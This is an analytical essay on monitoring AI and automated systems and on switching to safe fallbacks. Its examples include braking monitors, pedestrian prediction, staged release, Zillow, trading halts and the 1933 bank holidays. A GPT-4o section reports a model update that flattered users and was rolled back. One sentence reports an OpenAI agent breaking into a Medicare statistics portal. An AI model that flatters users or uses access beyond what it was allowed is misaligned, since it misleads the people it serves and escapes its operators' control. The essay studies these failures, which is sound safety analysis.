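In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) describe a monitor that takes two successive measurements and checks whether the model could have produced the second from the first. They use a further proof to derive this check from the safety proof, so that no assumption is left unmonitored by mistake.

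In the braking example, full braking should reduce the speed from 20 to 19.5 m/s in 0.1 seconds. If worn brakes reduce it only to 19.75, the motion doesn't fit the model. But sensor error can hide the mismatch. If each reading can be 0.2 m/s too high or too low, any measured drop from 0.1 to 0.9 m/s fits the model, including 0.25. After one second, the speed should have fallen by 5 m/s but has fallen by only 2.5, and sensor error can't explain a difference that large.

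Mitsch and Platzer distinguish two kinds of violation. In a control violation, the main controller chooses an action that the verified model does not allow. The monitor catches this before the action takes effect, so the fallback can replace it and the safety proof still applies. In a model violation, the monitor detects the mismatch only after the motion has happened. Their theorem for this case guarantees that the system would have been safe if the fallback had taken over when the violation began and the motion had then followed the model. With worn brakes, the motion would not follow the model, because the fallback relies on those brakes.

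### Two different alarms

A Simplex system with such a monitor can raise two alarms. A boundary alarm means the system is about to leave the recoverable set. A model alarm means the system no longer behaves as the model predicts.

Either can occur without the other. In the routing example, bridge traffic might come close to the limit in one hour by chance, even though average compliance has not changed. If compliance fell on a quiet Sunday, a monitor that only counted cars would not detect the change until a busy weekday.

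A wrong model can also put the boundary in the wrong place. If the brakes slow the car by only 2.5 m/s every second, it needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but the decision module still hands over at 43.2 metres.

| Brakes | Distance from the wall at 20 m/s | Boundary alarm | Can the car still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 60 m | no | yes |
| sound | 43 m | yes | yes |
| worn | 100 m | no | yes |
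| worn | 60 m | no | no |
| worn | 43 m | yes | no |

With worn brakes, the boundary alarm comes long after the last chance to stop. The fallback then works as designed, but the car still hits the wall at about 13.6 m/s (49 km/h). Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical failures in general can change how a system moves so that the original Simplex design no longer works.

Switching to the fallback is the right response to a boundary alarm, but the fallback may fail after a model alarm because its safety proof used the same model. The operator also needs to know which assumption failed and whether the fallback depends on it. Braking, for example, still works when only the steering is faulty.

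The monitor must also detect the fault in time. If the brakes wear out when the car is 120 metres from the wall, the car can travel another 40 metres before it must brake, so the monitor has two seconds to detect the fault and start braking. But the monitor can't detect weak brakes while the car isn't braking, just as the routing system couldn't detect drivers' impatience while it recommended only one length of detour.

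As a precaution, engineers can compute the boundary for a range of possible behaviours, as designers can do with a range of compliance rates. If they allow for braking anywhere between 2.5 and 5 m/s², the car has to switch at about 84 metres, nearly twice as early. It is then safe with the worn brakes, but not if they get any worse.

### Predicting a pedestrian

In some robots, the uncertain part of the model is a person. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, studied a small drone that flies across a room where someone is walking. The drone's model assumes that the person is heading for a known goal by a short route. The probability that the person takes step u is proportional to

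e^(βQ(u)),

where Q(u) is minus the length of the route to the goal if it begins with step u. When β is large, the model predicts that the person will almost certainly go straight to the goal. When β is zero, every step is equally likely.

Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its model, whereas researchers usually treat it as a measure of how rational a person is. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule after every step. It gives less weight to older steps, because the model may fit well at one moment and badly at the next. When confidence falls, the predicted positions spread out and the robot avoids a larger area. It rejects any point on its route where the predicted chance of a collision is above 1%, after allowing for its own worst-case steering error.

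Confidence can fall very quickly. Suppose the person can step straight ahead or take a sideways step that makes the route half a metre longer, and the robot considers β = 10 and β = 0.05 equally likely. The sideways step has a probability of 0.7% if β = 10 and 49% if β = 0.05. After one such step, the probability that β = 10 drops from 50% to about 1%. Seven steps straight ahead bring it back above 50%, if older steps keep their full weight. By contrast, one driver ignoring route advice is only weak evidence of a change.

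Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone crossed the room. They compared the adaptive method with fixed values of 0.05 and 10.

| Situation | Distance kept from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal, clear floor | similar for all three | similar for all three |
| Person avoids a coffee spill the robot doesn't know about | adaptive method kept further away | adaptive method faster |
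| Person walks to a goal the robot doesn't know about | similar for all three | adaptive method several seconds faster |

Safety therefore improved in only one of the two situations where the model was wrong. The 1% limit is also not a strict guarantee for a whole flight, because the robot approximates a route's risk by the risk at its most dangerous point. Fisac and colleagues say this approximation is optimistic, though frequent replanning reduces the problem. Even at the lowest confidence, β = 0, the model assumes the person moves at random rather than the worst case, in which they walk straight at the drone.

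*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) extended the method to several robots and people. It says any guarantee requires the predictions to adjust fast enough to keep containing people's actual paths. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) made the calculation much faster by running thousands of simulated paths in parallel. The program can update its prediction for one person 125 times a second. With five people in a room of about 10 by 5 metres, it made 11 updates a second, and the robot moved at an average of 0.7 m/s.

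At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions for several people filled most of the free space. The researchers fixed this by excluding fast movement from the predictions for anyone standing still. They still saw near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour.

The original experiment could not show how people respond to the robot, because it replayed recorded walks and the model assumed no reaction. In the real room, Lu and colleagues found that people often moved differently in response to the robot. Their prediction model has no term for this, so someone who steps aside for the robot can look the same as someone heading for an unknown goal.

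## Can detection come before serious harm?

In the braking example, the monitor had two seconds to detect worn brakes before the car could no longer stop. The routing operator has weeks, but the detector may need months. In both cases, safety depends on whether four steps fit into the time available:

detection + reporting + decision + recovery < time until the harm becomes unacceptable.

Detection ends with the alarm, reporting ends when the alarm reaches someone who can act on it, and the decision ends when that person orders a change. Recovery ends when the change has stopped the harm, provided that the system has a safe state to return to. If a single event is unacceptable, such as the collapse of the bridge, the time on the right side of the condition may be zero. Monitoring people's behaviour can't satisfy the condition then, so the designers have to rule out the event in some other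 way.

Suppose engineers decide that the bridge can take 10,000 crossings above its limit before it needs repair. If compliance falls suddenly from 60% to 50%, there are 500 excess crossings a day, so the operator has 20 days. With correlated drivers and one false alarm in 10,000 days, detection alone takes 88 days by the first-order formula and 57 days with the correction. If compliance instead falls by 0.1 points a day, the proof fails on day 50 and the bridge reaches 10,000 excess crossings around day 95, but the alarm comes on day 138. In both cases the bridge needs repair before the alarm comes, so the condition fails even if someone reads the alarm immediately.

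These delays are also averages. In the same normal model, about 1 in 20 sudden falls would go undetected for roughly five months. An operator who wants to meet the condition nearly every time has to plan for this five-month delay rather than the average.

### Constant, growing and compounding harm

If each person suffers the same harm every day, the total is

H = N × h × T,

where N is the number of people exposed, h is the harm per person per day and T is the total delay. In the routing example, 10,000 drivers a day get advice, and after the sudden fall there are 0.05 excess crossings for each of them. If reporting, decision and recovery take ten days together, T is 98 days and the total is 49,000 excess crossings.

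During the slow decline, the daily harm grows. The total n days after the proof fails is about 5n² crossings, or 48,000 after 98 days, almost the same as after the sudden fall. But the last ten days add 9,300 crossings, compared with 5,000 after the sudden fall, so a slow response adds nearly twice as much harm.

Harm can also compound, for example if people who follow bad advice pass it on to others. If the daily harm grows at a rate g, the total becomes

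H = N × h × (e^(gT) − 1)/g.

Suppose a system causes 500 units of harm on the first day, the limit is 10,000 units and the total delay is again 98 days. Without growth, the operator has 20 days before the harm reaches the limit. Releasing the system to a tenth as many people extends this to 200 days, which is longer than the delay. But if the daily harm doubles every 30 days, the operator has only about 75 days even with the smaller release, which is less than the delay. Cutting exposure therefore gains much less time when harm compounds, and cutting the delay matters more.

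The number of people exposed can grow during the delay. According to company figures that Kantrowitz reports in *OpenAI*, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in 60 days. At that rate, assuming a constant number of users would understate the harm over 98 days by about 14%.

### How many drivers can the limit allow?

For constant harm, the largest permitted exposure is L/(hT), where L is the harm limit. The bridge needs a different calculation because it has spare capacity. With 900 drivers an hour and 50% compliance, 450 cars cross it and there is no excess. With N drivers an hour, the excess is 0.5N − 450 cars an hour. Over 98 days of ten hours each, the total excess stays within 10,000 crossings if N is at most 920. For the slow decline, the same calculation gives a maximum of 898 drivers an hour.

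The operator can't reduce the number of drivers from 1,000 to 920 by advising fewer of them, because drivers who get no advice stay on the bridge and would make the overload worse. The town would have to keep 80 drivers an hour off the road by a method that doesn't depend on their trust, such as a signal that limits how many cars can enter.

The table shows the effect of this and three other changes after a sudden fall to 50%. Each row changes only one quantity.

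| Change | Detection | Response | Excess crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 days | 10 days | 49,000 |
| Respond within a day | 88 days | 1 day | 44,500 |
| Accept one false alarm a year | 57 days | 10 days | 33,500 |
| Reduce the correlation between drivers from 0.2 to 0.05 | 22 days | 10 days | 16,000 |
| Limit traffic to 900 drivers an hour | 88 days | 10 days | 0 |

Responding faster helps little here because detection takes up most of the delay. If drivers decided independently, detection would take less than an hour and nearly all the harm would come from the ten-day response. More information per day helps a lot, but the operator would have to reduce the correlation to about 0.02 to detect the fall within ten days and leave ten for the response. Limiting traffic is the only change in the table that meets the 10,000 limit, and it does so because the bridge has a fixed capacity.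 Limiting traffic would not help if compliance fell to 40%.

### Staged release

Operators can limit exposure by releasing a system to a small group first and enlarging the group in stages. How much this helps depends on whether people react independently.

Suppose that in a normal week 0.15% of a chatbot's users show signs of some harm, and that an update raises this to 0.16%. If the cases are independent, a CUSUM that needs 9.21 units of evidence, as in the routing example, raises an alarm after about 280 extra cases. That takes four weeks if the update goes to 700,000 users and 40 weeks if it goes to 70,000, so a smaller release delays the alarm without reducing the number of extra cases before it.

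A small release limits the number of extra cases that occur after the alarm. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). In a release to that many people, the alarm could come within about an hour, but a week-long response would then allow 120,000 extra cases. With 700,000 users, the same week would add 70. Because 280 extra cases occur before the alarm, a limit of 1,000 leaves 720 for the week of response. The update can then go to at most 7.2 million people, or 0.6% of ChatGPT's users.

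If people react to the same news, releasing to fewer users hardly delays the alarm, because most of the data from a larger release would be redundant. Harm before the alarm therefore falls in proportion to the number of users.

Staged release takes time, because each stage has to last long enough for detection and response. Going from 1,200 users to 1.2 billion in tenfold steps takes six increases. If the operator waits 98 days before each increase, full release comes about 19 months after the initial release. Few companies with competitors would wait that long unless an outside body required it.

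### What a small trial can miss

Some responses appear only when many people use a system. Suppose the detour gets slower as more cars take it, so that the perceived advantage in the logit formula for compliance falls steadily from 0.42 when the detour is empty to zero at 500 cars an hour.

| Drivers advised per hour | Compliance |
|---|---|
| 50 | 59.7% |
| 200 | 58.0% |
| 500 | 54.7% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% |

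A trial with 50 drivers an hour would correctly measure compliance at that scale, but the result would be wrong for the full release. Running the trial for longer would not help, because 50 drivers an hour are too few to create the crowding that puts drivers off the detour.

Other responses also depend on scale. A radio station has no reason to report on a system that few people use. Borrowers have more to gain from learning how to score well on a credit model if every lender relies on it.

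The operator can learn more by releasing the system to every driver in one small town than to 5% of drivers everywhere, because the trial would then include crowding and local gossip, though not national news. The operator could also extrapolate from one stage to the next, because the figures in the table fall faster at each step. But the 4-point standard error of a 30-day average is larger than the difference between the second and third stages.

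### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- *Thursday 24 April.* The rollout began. It reached all users on Friday.
- *Sunday 27 April.* After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the problem.
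- *Monday 28 April.* They began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thus took about three days to notice the problem, less than a day to take the first countermeasure and about five days in all to reverse the update. Nobody has published a count of the people harmed, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With today's user numbers, the same five days would reach about 2.4 times as many people. At that scale, an update that raised the weekly share of users with signs of harm by 0.01 percentage points, as in the earlier example, would cause about 86,000 extra cases before the reversal was complete.

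Detection was quick partly because users could see the flattery in a single conversation. The model had changed rather than the users, so the case is better evidence about response times than about detecting social drift. Recovery was also easy because the old version still existed and worked.

OpenAI had run a small trial before the release, comparing the new and old models on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage. Users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' ratings. It had also added such ratings to the model's training, which probably made the flattery worse. The trial failed because it measured approval, which flattery increases. A larger trial with the same measures would have given the same result more precisely.

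OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If the update had instead made users slowly more dependent on ChatGPT, two days of monitoring would have shown almost nothing.

Operators can also be slow when no social drift is involved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026, and that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but emailed the responsible agency only on 10 September.

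### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, a US property website, started buying homes directly from their owners in 2018. It made cash offers based partly on an algorithm, renovated the homes and resold them. Zillow (2021) told investors on 2 November 2021 that the business, Zillow Offers, relied on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. It aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home, but it gained 5.8% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth.

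A company can lose money using a model of house prices that is right on average, because owners choose whether to accept its offers. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it. Suppose the errors in its offers were normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4% of the home's true value. If sellers knew what their homes were worth and the 10% with the most generous offers accepted, Zillow would overpay by 7% on average, even though a test of the algorithm on all homes would find no bias. Real sellers also care about speed and convenience, so the actual effect was probably smaller.

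Zillow may have made its offers too high on purpose. Investors who are suing it allege that managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7% to catch up with competitors, and that purchases more than doubled in one quarter. A court order in Zillow's *Appendix* (2026) to a Supreme Court petition summarises these claims. No court has ruled on them, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027.

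The market changed at the same time. Bank of America figures cited in Fortune (2021) show that annual growth in the number of homes sold fell from 48% in May 2021 to about 3% by the autumn for homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, roughly the range in which Zillow bought most. The losses therefore came from some mixture of market changes, sellers' choices and perhaps the managers' own decisions, and the published figures do not separate them.

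On 18 October 2021, Zillow confirmed that it had stopped signing new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year, and blamed a backlog of renovations. Fifteen days later, it announced that it would close its home-buying programme (Zillow, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had overpaid for homes in the third quarter. That quarter began on 1 July, so up to 109 days passed between the first of these purchases and the pause.

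Stopping took even longer because Zillow still had to buy the homes it had under contract. Its stock of homes kept growing after the pause, and it expected to sell most of them only by the middle of 2022. It also expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had yet to buy, so nearly half of the expected loss came from purchases it completed after it had seen the problem. The loss estimate may have been too pessimistic, because Zillow (2022) told shareholders the following February that the homes were selling faster and on better terms than it had projected.

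According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, about 105 a day, and sold 3,032. At that rate, with three to six months between purchase and sale, Zillow would have bought about 9,700 to 19,400 homes before it learned what the first one was worth.

The harm account can be used to calculate a safer buying pace for Zillow. According to the investors' complaint, there were nearly 18,000 overpriced homes, which makes the expected loss about $31,000 a home. If Zillow had wanted to risk at most $100 million and allowed six months to notice the problem and stop, it could have bought about 18 homes a day, a sixth of its actual pace. However, its chief executive told investors that the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale, so it might not have been worth running at a pace that kept losses tolerable.

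Zillow could have looked for an earlier signal in how sellers responded to its offers. It learned within days or weeks whether an owner accepted, long before it resold the home. A sudden rise in the acceptance rate can mean that offers are too high, but it can also mean that owners are in more of a hurry to sell. To tell which, Zillow would have had to compare a sample of accepted offers with independent valuations. This check doesn't require resale prices, so it could have taken weeks instead of months.

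## Why do social systems lack the safe fallback that Simplex assumes?

An alarm reduces harm only if there is something safer to switch to. In a Simplex design, that is a fallback controller with a proven recoverable set. A social fallback may have no such set, perhaps because nobody has proved it safe or because the proof uses the same outdated model. People may also react badly to the switch or depend too heavily on the system to do without it, and their loss of trust may outlast the system. Some social fallbacks do work, however. Exchanges and governments have shut markets and banks during crises and reopened them successfully.

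### What a recoverable set would require

*Viability theory*, developed by the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, precisely describes a recoverable set. It studies how complex systems, including living ones and economies, can stay within limits under uncertainty (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011, *Overview and Organization*). The analyst specifies which states are acceptable, which actions are available and how the state changes. The *viability kernel* is the set of acceptable states from which some course of action keeps the state acceptable forever. From any state outside the kernel, the system will eventually break a limit, whatever anyone does.

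Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, apply the theory to a lake that farms pollute with phosphorus. In their example, the farms need an input L of at least 0.1, and the concentration P in the lake must not exceed 1.4. P changes at the rate

−0.7P + L + P⁸/(1 + P⁸).

The last term is the phosphorus that the lake recycles, which rises steeply when P is near 1. If the farms have already cut their input to 0.1 and P is 1.0, P falls and the lake recovers. If P is 1.2, it is still within the limit, but the lake gains phosphorus faster than it loses it, so P climbs past 1.4. The boundary between these outcomes is at about P = 1.09. Cutting the input below about 0.018 would still save the lake, but the farms could not survive on that. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on what else people insist on keeping,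 in this case the farms.

The routing system's state would have to include compliance, traffic volume and the town's ability to give advice without AI. The model would have to predict how drivers react to the fallback. The operator would also need to know the current state, but when drivers' decisions are correlated, a single day's compliance rate is too noisy to show which side of a boundary the town is on.

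*Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) points out that viability kernels are generally hard to compute. Designers can instead use a smaller set if they can prove that, from every state in it, some action keeps the system in the set.

### Proofs about people

Nobody has proved even a small set of this kind for a whole society. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and they add that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They also point out that if drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, a million safe test miles may no longer show that the cars are safe. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) lists safety and recovery among the fundamental challenges even for robots.

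However, a fallback with a narrow specification may not need a model of people. A barrier that lets only 450 cars an hour onto a bridge protects the bridge whatever drivers do, and engineers could prove that it works. But the queue might delay an ambulance, and cars that turn back might crowd a street beside a school. If the specification also covers those dangers, the proof depends on how drivers behave. The lack of proven controllers is therefore a weak objection to a fallback that protects one bridge, and becomes a strong one when the fallback has to keep a whole town safe.

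### Fallbacks that use the same model

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the usual argument for having a backup. If two components each fail with probability 1/n and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 1/n². For example, two such components that each fail once in 100 times would fail together once in 10,000.

If half of the main controller's failures come from an error in the social model, and the fallback relies on the same model, both will fail together at least once in 200 times. That is 50 times as often as if their failures were independent. Wang and colleagues warn that AI components that share data and internal representations can fail from a common cause. A simpler routing program would therefore be a poor fallback if its proof also depended on 55% compliance.

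Designers can often avoid this problem by listing the assumptions behind the fallback and checking whether the same change in behaviour would break both proofs. The barrier passes this check, and the fixed formulas of the standardised capital rule for banks largely pass it too.

### Dependence on the system

Suppose that before the town had an AI system, its traffic staff posted advice on roadside signs, and 60% of drivers followed it. The other 40% used the bridge, so the signs kept bridge traffic within the limit of 450 cars an hour as long as no more than 1,125 drivers an hour arrived. The AI system then makes journeys quicker, and 65% of drivers follow its advice. More people move to homes across the river, and traffic grows to 1,200 drivers an hour. With the AI system, 420 cars an hour use the bridge. If the town goes back to the signs, 480 do, even though 60% of drivers still follow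 them.

Withdrawing a system can also hurt people directly. By OpenAI's estimated rate, about 1.8 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users show unusual emotional attachment to it, though nobody knows how many of them would suffer if they lost access.

Dependence usually makes withdrawal slow and difficult, but still possible. The town could return to the signs over several months while it limited traffic or strengthened the bridge. But the system would keep doing harm during those months, so the operator would have to compare that harm with the harm of stopping at once.

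### Trust that does not come back

Some effects remain after their cause has gone. *Hysteresis* means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. A small model shows how this could defeat the roadside signs, with traffic back at 1,000 drivers an hour:

- 25% of drivers follow any reasonable advice.
- Another 35% copy other drivers, and follow the advice only if at least half of all drivers do.
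- The remaining 40% never follow it.
- Habits change slowly. Each day, compliance closes 2% of the gap between its present level and the level these rules imply.

With good advice, compliance is stable at both 60% and 25%. The copiers comply at 60% because they see most drivers complying, but at 25% they see too few doing so to join them.

Now the AI system takes over when compliance is at 60% and sends drivers on slow detours. The share of drivers who follow advice regardless of what others do drops from 25% to 10%. Under the rules, compliance then moves toward 45%, and after t days it is 45 + 15 × 0.98ᵗ percent. It falls below the proof's limit of 55% just after day 20, and below 50% on day 55. The copiers then start to stop following advice, and compliance falls toward 10%.

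The table shows what happens if the town removes the AI system and its staff return to giving good advice on the signs.

| Day the staff take over | Compliance that day | Long-run compliance | Cars on the bridge per hour (limit 450) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 60% | 400 |
| 50 | 50.5% | 60% | 400 |
| 60 | 46% | 25% | 750 |
| 75 | 37% | 25% | 750 |

If drivers' behavior is correlated and the detector is limited to one false alarm per 10,000 days, even a detector that knew this path in advance would raise the alarm only around day 75. Removing the system then would leave compliance at 25%, and 300 too many cars would drive onto the bridge every hour despite the signs that once protected it.

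The town would have to win over more than 25% of drivers to get compliance back above half, even though the slow detours put off only 15%. If it paid all the copiers to follow the signs, compliance would rise from 25% to 50% in about two months. The town could then stop paying, because the copiers would again see most drivers complying.

In viability terms, the recoverable set for the signs is compliance of 55% or more. Between 50% and 55%, the bridge is overloaded for a while but compliance returns. Below 50%, it never does. The boundary is sharp because all copiers are assumed to have the same threshold. If their thresholds varied widely, compliance might recover gradually from any level. The operator can't safely test for the boundary, because finding it would mean crossing it.

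### Trading halts

An exchange can stop trades without predicting what traders will do, because it only has to stop matching their orders. The best-known successful halt came on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. The E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, also fell. According to the regulators' report quoted in Mother Jones (2010), one firm's algorithm had sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts, worth $1.9 billion, by 2:45 p.m. New York time.

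*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) gives the account of CME Group, which owns the exchange. Many traders had left *stop orders*, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. One such order, for 150 contracts at 1,062 points, pushed the price down to 1,060.25 and set off others. After another order for 150 contracts, the price reached 1,056, where more stop orders were waiting. The exchange's software then stopped matching orders for five seconds. During the pause, traders could cancel or change their orders and enter new ones with a stated price. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen to 1,097.

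Duffy had a stake in crediting the pause, but the regulators also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during it. Several conditions made this possible. Falling prices were causing more selling, so a short break could interrupt the fall, and traders lost little by waiting five seconds. The exchange also controlled all trading in the contract.

That control was missing for individual shares, which trade on many exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture, but less than two minutes later one of its shares sold elsewhere for one cent. Duffy believes that orders had moved to venues without similar protection. A five-second pause may also do little when prices fall for a lasting reason. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought five seconds might be too short after major news.

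### Selling before a halt

Investors who expect a trading halt have a reason to sell while they still can. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues studied this *magnet effect* in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) by modeling a market with and without trading halts, as MIT Sloan explains. In the model, the price swung more widely as it neared the level that triggers a halt, which made a halt more likely. Their analysis of real market data supported these predictions.

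*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* reports that market-wide halts on 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to calm the Chinese market. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the pull of a price limit on individual shares grew sixfold, by one measure, when the market index came within 3% of triggering a general halt. That result is based on a small group of shares.

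The evidence from the US in March 2020 is more favourable. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times that month. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, but also cited the New York Stock Exchange's report that the market then steadied near that level on three of the four days. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders held back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found larger price swings just after trading resumed, but also more buying of the worst-hit shares.

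The prospect of a trading halt can speed up selling, but doesn't always do so. The effect may depend on what triggers the halt. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, it is weaker when the trigger is how much prices swing rather than a fixed price. An AI lender faces a similar risk if it announces that it will stop lending when defaults reach 5%, because customers may borrow as much as they can when defaults reach 4%.

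### The bank holidays of 1933

Closing the banks made one American panic worse and ended another within a month (Silber, 2009, *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*). On 14 February 1933, the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state to prevent one Detroit bank from failing. People elsewhere took this as proof that banks were unsafe and rushed to withdraw cash. Between 8 February and 8 March, the public's currency holdings rose from $5.47 billion to $7.25 billion.

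President Roosevelt closed all the country's banks from 6 March. On 12 March, he told the public over the radio that only sound banks would reopen, and the first reopened the next day. Depositors queued to put their money back, and by the end of the month they had returned two-thirds of the cash they had withdrawn since early February.

Silber attributes the difference to the Emergency Banking Act, which Congress passed on 9 March. It let the Federal Reserve print extra currency against a bank's assets, and Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses the Reserve Banks made on these loans. Together, these measures amounted to a full guarantee of deposits in reopened banks, so depositors no longer had a reason to withdraw their money before others did. Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore instead credit the economy's recovery to the later fall in the dollar's value. Silber replies that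 share prices rose 15% on 15 March, the first day of trading after the closure.

Michigan had only closed its banks, while the national government could also remove the reason for the panic with a guarantee. Few societies have a similar guarantee ready for a failing AI system. For example, a town can't promise drivers that every detour will be fast.

Nor did anyone know in advance that the plan would work. The acting head of the national bank regulator later recalled that "no one knew how the public would react when the banks reopened." Officials could not have properly examined thousands of banks in a week. The fallback also did harm, because 4,215 banks with almost $4 billion of deposits were still closed in mid-April.

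### Authorisation that expires

Even without a proven fallback, scheduled re-verification can limit how long a system runs on old evidence, because the system's permit expires unless the operator renews it.

In the hysteresis example, a 90-day permit would expire too late, because drivers' trust passes the point of no return on day 55. A 30-day permit would expire in time. Suppose that to renew it, the operator must show with 95% confidence that average compliance over the 30 days was at least 55%. The measured average has a standard error of 4 points, so it would have to be at least 61.6%. During the decline, the operator would fail this review about 91% of the time. But if compliance had stayed at 60%, the operator would still fail about 65% of the time, and the town would lose a working system.

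Expiry also requires a safe fallback, since a lapse is itself a withdrawal. The fallback itself should not expire. The emergency currency of 1933 followed the design of a 1908 law that was due to expire on 30 June 1914. Congress happened to extend the law by a year, and the Treasury needed it in August 1914 to prevent a panic when the First World War began.

### Actions that the town can undo

The operator could also forbid actions with lasting effects, but it may not recognise them. In the hysteresis model, every slow detour ends when the driver gets home, and only the accumulated loss of trust is permanent. The operator therefore has to limit the total loss of trust. If detours never put off more than 10% of drivers, compliance stays above half and returns to 60% once the detours stop.

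Under such a limit, the system has to avoid some efficient detours because drivers dislike them, and it can't make lasting changes that would benefit the town. Setting the limit also requires estimating how much trust drivers can lose before they stop coming back.

### Staff who can still take over

The town has to keep using the old procedure to keep it in working order. Suppose its staff run the signs one day in every four weeks, and the AI system's advice saves each complying driver three minutes more than theirs does. With 6,000 complying drivers a day, each practice day adds 300 hours of driving, or about 3,900 hours a year. The town also has to pay the staff's salaries.

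The 1933 bank holiday shows the value of a procedure that people already know. Officials could copy the currency scheme of 1914, and the government printers delivered the first new notes 24 hours after getting the order.

Practice keeps the staff skilled, but it doesn't preserve the public's trust. If staff take over on day 75 of the hysteresis example, compliance still settles at 25%, however well they run the signs. Staff who rely on the AI system's traffic forecasts would also share its errors.

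### Proofs that allow for bad reactions

Designers can instead try to make the system safe under many different reactions, so that they need a fallback less often. Alvarez and colleagues propose a version of this for groups whose members disagree about how a lake works. Their *guaranteed viability kernel* contains only states from which the group can keep the lake in an acceptable condition even if its members' models conflict. This set can't be larger than the kernel of any single model, and it may be empty.

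The routing system's proof could cover the stable low level of compliance, 25%. The town would then need a bridge that can carry 750 cars an hour, or it would have to admit only 600 drivers an hour instead of 1,000. If it limited admission, it would turn away 400 drivers every hour, even in years when 60% comply and only 240 cars an hour use a bridge that can carry 450.
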